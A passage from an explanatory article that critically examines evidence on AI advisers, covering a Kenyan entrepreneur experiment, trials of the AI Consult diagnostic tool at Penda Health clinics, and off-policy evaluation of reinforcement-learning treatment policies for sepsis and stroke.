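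The estimated gap between high and low performers has also shrunk as the analysis changed. It was 0.27 standard deviations in the early working papers, nearly 0.25 in a later preprint of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and "over 0.20" in the journal version. All three estimates come from the same experiment, so they do not independently confirm the gap.

Some evidence of uneven effects doesn't depend on dividing the owners into groups. After the experiment began, all four measures of sales and profit varied more in the AI group than in the control group. The standard deviation of monthly profit was about 34,100 shillings in the AI group and 27,900 in the control group, though the two had been nearly equal before. If the assistant had changed everyone's profit by the same amount, the spread would have stayed the same. But a few large businesses can strongly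 affect a standard deviation, so this evidence is modest.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues argue that low and high performers got similar help but used it differently. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and the median user in each received 15 pieces of advice. In the revised working paper, a machine-learning model predicted from an owner's questions whether the business was a low or high performer. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the assistant's answers. The test was small, and the interval for the model's accuracy on the questions ran from 42% to 58%, so it could have missed modest differences.

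Owners seem to have acted on the advice. A word in the assistant's answers was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's later description of changes to the business, after the researchers adjusted for the words in the owner's questions. The adjustment matters because a poultry farmer would ask about chickens, get advice about chickens and report changes involving chickens even if the advice had no influence. The assistant had no information about owners beyond their messages, so adjusting fully for those messages would remove this kind of confounding. Matching single words is only a rough adjustment, but a second analysis based on meaning gave a similar result.

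High and low performers described different changes to their businesses. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Access had no clear effect on such mentions among high performers, but those with the assistant used more uncommon words, which the researchers take as a sign of more specific changes. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. Otis and colleagues conclude that high performers chose the suggestions that suited their businesses, while low performers followed generic ones that cost them money.

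This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that access had different effects. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so comparing low performers with and without it is fair, and the assistant may well have led some of them to offer discounts. Even this needs confirmation, because the researchers looked for discounts and advertising after reading examples from the same texts. But neither discounts nor high performance were assigned at random. An owner may cut prices because sales are already falling, in which case the low profits caused the discount. High performers may have had better judgement, or they may have had more cash or a better location, which would let them carry out suggestions that others could not.

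Two calculations from the published figures suggest that discounts and advertising only partly explain the low performers' losses. About 53% of low performers with the assistant mentioned these practices, but so did 55% of high performers in the control group, so they are also common among stronger businesses. And if the extra 12 in every 100 low performers who mentioned them accounted for the whole group's loss of nearly 10%, each would have had to lose about 80% of revenue and profit, which a few discounts are unlikely to cause. Owners who would have discounted anyway may have cut prices further on the assistant's advice, which a count of mentions would miss, but other changes probably contributed.

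The paper's explanation for the results changed between versions, which is another reason for caution. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues suggested that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. They had scored each question by how closely its wording resembled a message from a business in serious trouble, and found weak evidence that low performers' questions scored higher. In the revised version, they reported no meaningful difference in the questions and attributed the results to the owners' choices instead. The estimated effects of access were the same in both versions. The planned survey questions did not identify the cause either, since seven measures, covering areas such as management, innovation and use of time, showed no consistent pattern.

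The journal abstract says, with suitable caution, that the difference "appear[s]" to come from the advice owners chose to implement. The publisher's summary of a later article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, calls weaker performers' lack of judgement "the culprit". To test that claim, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of low performers either help in selecting suggestions or an assistant that never recommends discounts. If poor choices caused the losses, either change should reduce them.

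### Whether other experiments agree

As of October 2026, no repeat of the Kenyan experiment appears to have been published, and the closest comparable studies have mixed results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which randomly chosen customer-service agents were given an AI assistant. Lower-performing agents benefited most. Using the assistant seems to have disrupted the work of top performers, who responded more slowly and had more customers come back immediately with the same problem. Answering a customer is a much narrower task than running a business, and an agent has fewer ways to choose badly among suggestions. The result is compatible with the Kenyan one, but it shows that AI assistance does not always favour stronger performers.

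*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) uses field experiments in online retail to compare larger, longer-established sellers with smaller, newer ones. The estimated gains were often greater for the smaller sellers, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Unlike the Kenyan owners, the sellers did not have to choose and carry out open-ended advice, so these experiments are at best a related test.

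The design of the adviser may matter as much as the skill of the user. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, likens the Kenyan assistant to a brainstorming engine because it offers several ideas and leaves the owner to choose. He mentions that a forthcoming trial by Otis tested a differently designed mentor on a similar population and got quite different results. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for combining AI advice with human coaches. If either approach prevents the losses among weaker businesses, the split found in 2023 may be due more to how the assistant presented its advice than to which owners can benefit from AI.

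## A diagnostic assistant in Nairobi clinics: better notes, no clear change for patients

Researchers judged the assistant in the Kenyan business experiment mainly by the owners' sales and profits. At a chain of clinics in Nairobi, researchers judged a diagnostic assistant by having independent physicians rate what clinicians had written in patients' records and having callers ask the patients how they were. The ratings clearly improved with the assistant, but in two large studies the patients' outcomes did not clearly change.

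The chain, Penda Health, handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. They treat people of all ages for almost any complaint. The assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, the same model as in the UK trial of personal advice. It checks the notes each time an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, but the officer makes every decision. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open, and a red alert pops up and stays until the officer acknowledges it.

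### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on five-point scales, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The two lowest scores counted as errors. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

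Going by the published figures, raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Yet when Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of the group without AI and 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily produce that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Most of the errors evidently did not stop people from recovering within eight days, so preventing some errors could not have changed the recovery rate much.

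The raters also saw only the record, so they could not tell whether an officer had listened to a child's chest without writing it down or had never listened. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in history-taking and examination, where a fuller note would help most. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only a little more often than chance about whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would make a difference between the groups harder to detect, but a shared preference for fuller notes could make the AI group's care look better than it was.

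When two OpenAI models rated the records instead, the reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. In this study, a language model had prompted the officers to improve their notes before other language models graded them. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

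Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Patients who received medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Someone who wants an antibiotic for a cold may be satisfied with a bad prescription. An assistant that prevented such prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to try other clinics and seem to have made care worse.

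### The randomised trial

The second study began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians independently judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

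This cluster-randomised trial randomly assigned each officer, with all of that officer's patients, to one group. If it had assigned patients individually, officers could have applied what they learned from the alerts to control patients too.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the AI group divided by the odds in the control group, was 1.08, slightly worse for the AI group. But the main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), or 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. Because failure was rare, an odds ratio here is nearly the same as the ratio of the failure rates. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the two failure rates, whereas NPR's *This AI tool promises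 a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in failures. Both correctly add that the difference was not statistically significant.

### How a higher failure rate became a lower odds ratio

The two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients in the trial saw officers with AI Consult and only 24 saw officers without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 and 401. Clinics averaged six or seven officers each, so chance can easily produce such imbalances. The 2025 rollout had split the clinicians within each clinic, but the trial's published methods don't describe doing this.

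Eight of the clinics had more AI patients than control patients, and they account for 70% of the AI group but only 32% of the control group. If treatment failed more often at those clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the AI group would look worse overall. Agweyu and colleagues do not tabulate failures by clinic, so the failure numbers in the first two rows below are invented, but the patient numbers and the totals are real.

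| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more AI patients | 88 of 3,291 failed (2.7%) | 52 of 1,511 failed (3.4%) |
| Eight clinics with more control patients | 14 of 1,402 failed (1.0%) | 42 of 3,143 failed (1.3%) |
| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 failed (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 failed (2.0%) |

In this version, the tool lowers the failure rate by about a quarter in each set of clinics but not overall. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. The reversal happens only if failure is about two and a half times as common in the first set of clinics as in the second.

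A few busy officers could have a similar effect. Suppose nine officers see 100 patients each and treatment fails for 1% of them, while a tenth sees 400 patients and treatment fails for 4%. The failure rate among all patients is 1.9%, but the average of the ten officers' rates is 1.3%. A statistical model that adjusts for officers gives the tenth officer's failures less weight because it attributes some of them to that officer's own habits or patients.

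Some adjustment of this kind is clearly right, since comparing patients within a clinic is fairer than comparing patients at Kawangware with those at Pipeline. Further adjustment for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience changed the odds ratio only to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). But the data can support only a rough correction, because the 196 failures amount to about 12 per clinic and fewer than two per officer. With so few, the adjustment relies on the assumption that differences between clinics and between officers follow a regular statistical pattern and are unrelated to who received the tool. At Kawangware, a 2% failure rate would produce on average about half a failure among the 24 control patients, so that clinic provides almost no evidence about the tool.

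Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 separate comparisons would be, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

The unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08 is at the very top of the adjusted interval, so the adjustment moved the estimate by about as much as its margin of error. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but readers can trust it only moderately until they can see the failures for each clinic and group. The results are a little more doubtful because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Those 90 patients are a small share of the 9,691, but their outcomes could matter when there were only 196 failures.

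### Why 9,691 patients were too few

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2% to 1%, *n* is about 2,300. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, it is 7.84 × 0.034375 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800. The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, enough to detect a fall by half but not by a quarter.

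Clustering raises the required sample size. Patients of the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits and often live in the same neighbourhood, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per officer, that implies a ρ of 0.006, so even a slight resemblance increases the required sample by half. The assumption looks reasonable in hindsight, because the reported interval is about as wide as a design effect of 1.4 would make it.

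Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would then take about 16,200 patients per group. The trial had 4,700 per group, equivalent to about 3,100 independent patients, which gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting such a fall. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if AI Consult prevented a quarter of all failures.

Detecting changes in rarer outcomes requires far larger trials. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Researchers would need about 60,000 patients in each group to detect a reduction of a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.28%, even before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. NPR does not report which difference he had in mind, but a trial would need about that many people to detect a fall in treatment failure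 from 2.0% to 1.75% with a design effect of 1.5.

### Advice that reaches the control group

Assigning each officer to one group did not stop the groups from influencing each other, which trialists call contamination. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. During the 2025 rollout, one clinician said that better notes in the AI group were having "a ripple effect on non users of AI". In the trial, a configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult.

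Earlier experience with the tool may matter more. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and they suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Some may have only learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Unless the trial kept the allocation from the rollout, about half of its control officers could have used the tool for up to 11 weeks shortly before the trial. If the lessons lasted, these officers' control patients would have received some of the benefit.

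Suppose that AI Consult lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and that control officers get a fifth of that benefit. Their failure rate is then 1.9%, the observed difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, and the trial needs about 50% more patients. Assigning whole clinics would reduce this problem, but there were only 16 clinics, with nearly 600 trial patients each, and the design effect would exceed 4 at the same ρ.

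### Good alerts, partly followed

The panel of Kenyan family physicians who judged the failures also rated the records of 2,000 visits and, as in 2025, preferred the AI group's work. The AI group's odds of a better rating were 1.74 times the other group's for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27).

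The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, and judged 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

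Officers don't fully follow every alert, which limits how large an effect the trial could find. Suppose 40% of visits produce a red alert, as in the 2025 rollout, and officers fully follow a fifth of the alerts. Then officers fully follow an alert in 8% of visits. If those visits were no riskier than others, preventing every failure among them would lower the overall failure rate only from 2.0% to 1.84%. The largest possible effect is probably bigger than this, because alerts tend to mark riskier cases, partial following may help, and officers also act on yellow advice.

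During the rollout, Penda had pressed its clinicians to act on the alerts. From March 2025, colleagues coached them, and managers showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed near 40% in the other group, where the software logged alerts without displaying them. Before the coaching, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, with an interval that included zero. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial may have tested a weaker programme than the one that produced the 13% figure.

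### Why better ratings might not help patients

The benefit may be real but small. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient, so at that rate each failure prevented would cost about $8 in model fees, before staff time and development. A clinic network could well find this worthwhile. A trial of more than 30,000 patients, with officers balanced within each clinic, could show whether the benefit exists.

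The notes may have improved more than the care. In the trial, outcomes that depend less on the wording of a note did not clearly improve. For example, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients in the AI group and 79% in the control group. But spending on antibiotics fell by an estimated 15 cents per patient, so the tool seems to have changed something besides the notes.

The best evidence for this reading comes from Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The analysis of these ratings covers 491 visits. Academic physicians who saw only the written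 records of some patients preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infection that did come back negative. It did not significantly increase the detection of any of the three conditions.

The Nigerian workers had less medical training than Penda's officers, and they used a different tool that gave feedback only once. They did not treat anyone in the study, so Abaluck and colleagues could not measure the tool's effect on patients' health. Still, the results show that reviewers who rely on records can see an improvement that a physician who has examined the patient does not. Researchers could repeat this design at Penda, or send actors with scripted symptoms to the clinics and record what the officers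 ask, examine and prescribe.

Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, offers a third explanation in the University of Birmingham statement. Many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change few outcomes. If he is right, the benefit should be larger among people with serious illness. Trials in such patients would also need fewer participants. If treatment normally failed for 10% of them, detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 2,000 patients per group, compared with 10,800 if it failed for 2%. Neither figure accounts for clustering.

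Fourteen days may also be too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If an officer in the trial had missed such a defect and the child's cold had cleared within two weeks, the researchers would probably have recorded a successful treatment.

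However, delayed benefits should usually begin with some difference in early care, and the trial found little sign of one for high blood pressure, the chronic condition where it might be expected. Officers newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of eligible adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers could test whether the tool catches other slow-developing conditions by following the same patients for a year or more and counting the diagnoses that officers missed at the first visit.

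## Treatment recommendations for sepsis and stroke: judging advice from past records

The Nairobi trial was too small to show whether the assistant helped patients. Hospitals have records of far more patients, including the treatments doctors chose and whether the patients survived. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate from these records how patients would have fared under a new treatment policy. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, because the records come from decisions made under a different policy. It is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk, but it can make a poor policy look excellent.

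### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), but they disagree about the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned doses from past cases.

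The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, and its developers tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and assigned each step to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as heart rate and laboratory results. Each step had 25 possible actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The only rewards were +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Survival meant being alive after 90 days in the Boston data and leaving hospital alive in the test data. The developers estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated which action in each state gave the highest expected reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns sequences of actions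 that maximise a long-run reward.

In the test data, the estimated policy value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Patients died least often when their doctors' doses matched the system's. The AI Clinician would generally have given less fluid than the doctors did, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

On this scale, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, or less after allowing for the model's small discount on later rewards. The actual death rate in the test hospitals was 16.4%. By this estimate, better doses of two familiar treatments would have prevented at least half the deaths. The paper notes that every new sepsis treatment of the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. Such a large estimated benefit is a reason to examine the method closely.

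### Why patients with matching doses survive

Doctors give the highest doses to the patients in most danger. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for a treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome. This confounding made aspirin look deadly in the example from Hernán and Robins.

Confounding by indication can make almost any dosing policy look good. Suppose a policy recommends very little vasopressor for everyone. Patients whose doses were close to the recommendation received little because they were not very ill, and most of them lived. Patients who received far more did so because they were close to death. Mortality is therefore lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommendation, even if the policy is useless.

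Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, demonstrated this with 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. (Several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.) They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for three policies: one learned by a computer, one that chose doses at random, and one that never gave treatment. All three curves had the same shape, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable. The random policy did well because most of the doses it could choose were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so it resembled no treatment.

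### Reweighting old decisions

A better method compares patients in the same state and adjusts for how often doctors chose each action. Suppose there are 200 patients, 100 mild cases and 100 severe, and doctors treat some of them.

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 survived (90%) | 72 of 80 survived (90%) |
| Severe cases | 48 of 80 survived (60%) | 10 of 20 survived (50%) |
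| All cases | 66 of 100 survived (66%) | 82 of 100 survived (82%) |

Treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in severe cases and makes no difference in mild ones. Untreated patients still survive more often overall, because most of them have mild cases.

To estimate what would happen if doctors treated everyone, an analyst lets the treated patients stand in for the rest. The 20 treated mild cases represent all 100 mild cases, so each counts 5 times. The 80 treated severe cases represent all 100 severe cases, so each counts 1.25 times. This gives 18 × 5 + 48 × 1.25 = 150 survivors out of 200, or 75%. The same calculation for treating nobody gives 72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 140 survivors, or 70%, so treating everyone is better by 5 percentage points.

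The multipliers 5 and 1.25 are importance weights. In general, the weight for a single decision is

*w* = π(*a*|*s*) ÷ *b*(*a*|*s*)

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the new policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *b*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the doctors took it. Doctors took the action with probability *b*, and multiplying *b* by π/*b* leaves π, so each action counts as often as it would under the new policy.

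This works only if the records contain every confounder and the analyst estimates *b* accurately. It also requires overlap, meaning that doctors in similar cases sometimes took each action the new policy would take.

A patient with sepsis undergoes many decisions in a row, and the weight for the whole stay is the product of the weights for each decision. If patient *i* has weight *wᵢ* and outcome *Rᵢ*, there are two common ways to estimate the policy value from *n* patients:

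importance sampling: (1/*n*) × Σ*wᵢRᵢ*

weighted importance sampling: Σ*wᵢRᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*

Plain importance sampling is correct on average, but a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues obtained estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the total weight, so its estimates always stay within the range of observed outcomes. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow.

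When rewards arrive during treatment, analysts can weight each one using only the decisions made up to that point. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) gives a stepwise estimator of this kind. It doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end.

### How few records count

Most learned policies recommend exactly one action in each state, so a patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once has a weight of zero. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time at each of 20 steps, independently, the chance that they agree at every step is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. That would leave about 220 usable records out of 19,275. With 90% agreement, about 12% of records would be usable, and with 95%, about 36%.

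The matching patients also tend to have shorter stays. At 80% agreement, a patient who needed 4 decisions has a 41% chance of matching throughout, about 35 times the chance of a patient who needed 20. The weights are meant to correct for this by counting each matching patient with 20 decisions as about 87 patients and each with 4 decisions as about 2.4. But the estimate then depends heavily on what happened to the few matching patients with long stays.

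Gottesman and colleagues found an even smaller overlap than this example suggests. Of 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 were treated as the learned policy recommended throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched the full treatment of only 167 patients. With 25 equally weighted patients and a death rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

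The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of zero by evaluating a slightly different policy, which took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This changes little in practice. If doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action or a particular alternative, a patient who received the alternative would get about 1/2,400 of the weight of one who received the recommended action, and each further disagreement would reduce the weight again.

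The usual way to check for this problem is to calculate the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ*wᵢ*)² ÷ Σ*wᵢ*²

For 100 patients with equal weights, the formula gives 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, it gives 199² ÷ 10,099, or about 4, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one from 4 patients. Gottesman and colleagues used the term more loosely, for the number of patients with non-zero weights. That number is never smaller than the formula's result, so 25 may overstate the information they had.

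### How giving no treatment can win

Suppose, in the example of 200 patients, that doctors treat all 100 severe cases and 60 survive. Weighted importance sampling can then use only the untreated mild cases to evaluate a policy of never treating anyone, and it estimates a survival rate of 90%. Under the doctors' care, 150 of the 200 patients survive, or 75%. Abandoning treatment therefore seems to raise survival by 15 points, when it would actually lower survival to 70%. More data of the same kind would not help, because there would still be no untreated severe cases to reweight.

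In one analysis of real sepsis records by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat both the doctors and the learned policy. They also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no records of what happened without treatment, so it recommended a rarely tried option over one with known bad results.

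### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's results showed the same warning sign. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' care. They also argued that the evaluation favoured the AI policy. If a very ill patient dies after treatment that differs from the AI's recommendation, the death counts against the doctors but barely affects the AI's score. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases.

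The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs came only from the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefited in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

Their answer shows that the AI policy was not in effect a policy of no treatment, but the estimate may still be unsound because the AI's score came mainly from patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. Readers would need to know how many such patients there were and how ill they were. According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), the original paper did not report an effective sample size.

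In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They offered this as evidence that the system avoided rare decisions, but it is weak reassurance about a sequence of decisions. If the choices are independent, doctors would take an action they choose 5% of the time three times in a row in only 1 of 8,000 cases. Even at 50% agreement, their decisions would match the system's throughout a typical 14-step stay in only about 1 of 16,000 cases.

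Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This is a useful check on how well the model predicts the results of ordinary care, but it provides little information about treatments that doctors rarely gave.

Jeter and colleagues tried to rebuild the system and showed a patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The developers objected that this was a single example from a different model. Jeter and colleagues had used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and had divided their records into one-hour steps. These objections seem right, and the rebuilt model is poor evidence about the original, but the criticism of the evaluation does not depend on the rebuilt version.

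The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to learn from blood pressure as well as survival, because vasopressors act almost at once and a model trained only on survival may miss the connection. They added that a four-hour step can hide a sudden fall in pressure, the treatment and the recovery, so the record seems to show a vasopressor given to someone with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse but defended survival as the goal. Earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and some treatments that improved short-term measurements had reduced survival. Rewarding an early measurement makes individual decisions easier to assess, but it may reward treatments that do not improve survival.

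The developers said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and both teams wanted it tested on new patients before anyone relied on it.

### Using a model where records don't match

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average outcome for a patient in state *s* who receives action *a* now and follows the new policy from then on. It does not need a patient's whole treatment sequence to match the new policy.

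Analysts start with the last decision and fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the patient's state and the action taken. Then they move back one decision, use the model to predict each patient's outcome if the new policy had made the last decision, and fit a second model to those predictions. The target for each earlier decision is *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)), where *r* is any immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, *Q* is the model fitted for the next decision, π is the new policy and *s*′ is the next state. They repeat this back to the first decision, then average the predictions for all patients under the new policy to get the policy value.

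A patient whose doctor disagreed with the policy on the second day can still provide information about the first day. But where doctors never took the recommended action, the model must extrapolate from different cases. Gottesman and colleagues tried a related method, which builds a full model of how patients change from step to step. It produced values as high as about 70, although about 50 would already mean that every patient with a stay of average length survived.

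Taking the policy's value directly from the *Q* function that selected it is an even less reliable shortcut. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick actions whose estimates are too high. In about 450 training runs on stroke records, Rhee obtained values 5 to 131 times as large with this shortcut as with fitted Q-evaluation.

Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. For a single decision, the estimate is

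(1/*n*) × Σ[*Q̂*(*sᵢ*, π(*sᵢ*)) + *wᵢ*(*Rᵢ* − *Q̂*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*))]

where *Q̂* is the model's prediction. The second term corrects the model's errors wherever the doctors' action matched the policy. Suppose, in the original example of 200 patients, that a model predicts 70% survival for untreated severe cases. It expects 14 survivors among the 20 such patients, but only 10 survived. Each of these patients has a weight of 5, so the shortfall of 4 becomes 20 among all 100 severe cases, and the estimate falls from 70% to the correct 50%.

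The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is right in large samples if either the model or the weights are right. But if doctors treated every severe case, there would be no untreated severe cases from which to correct the model. When few records match, the estimate depends mostly on the model. In the sepsis data, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors under a doubly robust estimator, but the advantage disappeared under a weighted estimator that used no model.

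### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Rhee's study concerns drugs that prevent further blood clots after a stroke. It uses a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 large Korean hospitals, mainly the 44,894 admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chooses among six drug combinations in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward depends mostly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One point on that scale changes the reward by about 0.167.

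Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation to compare the learned policy with the doctors' decisions under several definitions of the reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month result relative to the one expected on admission | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
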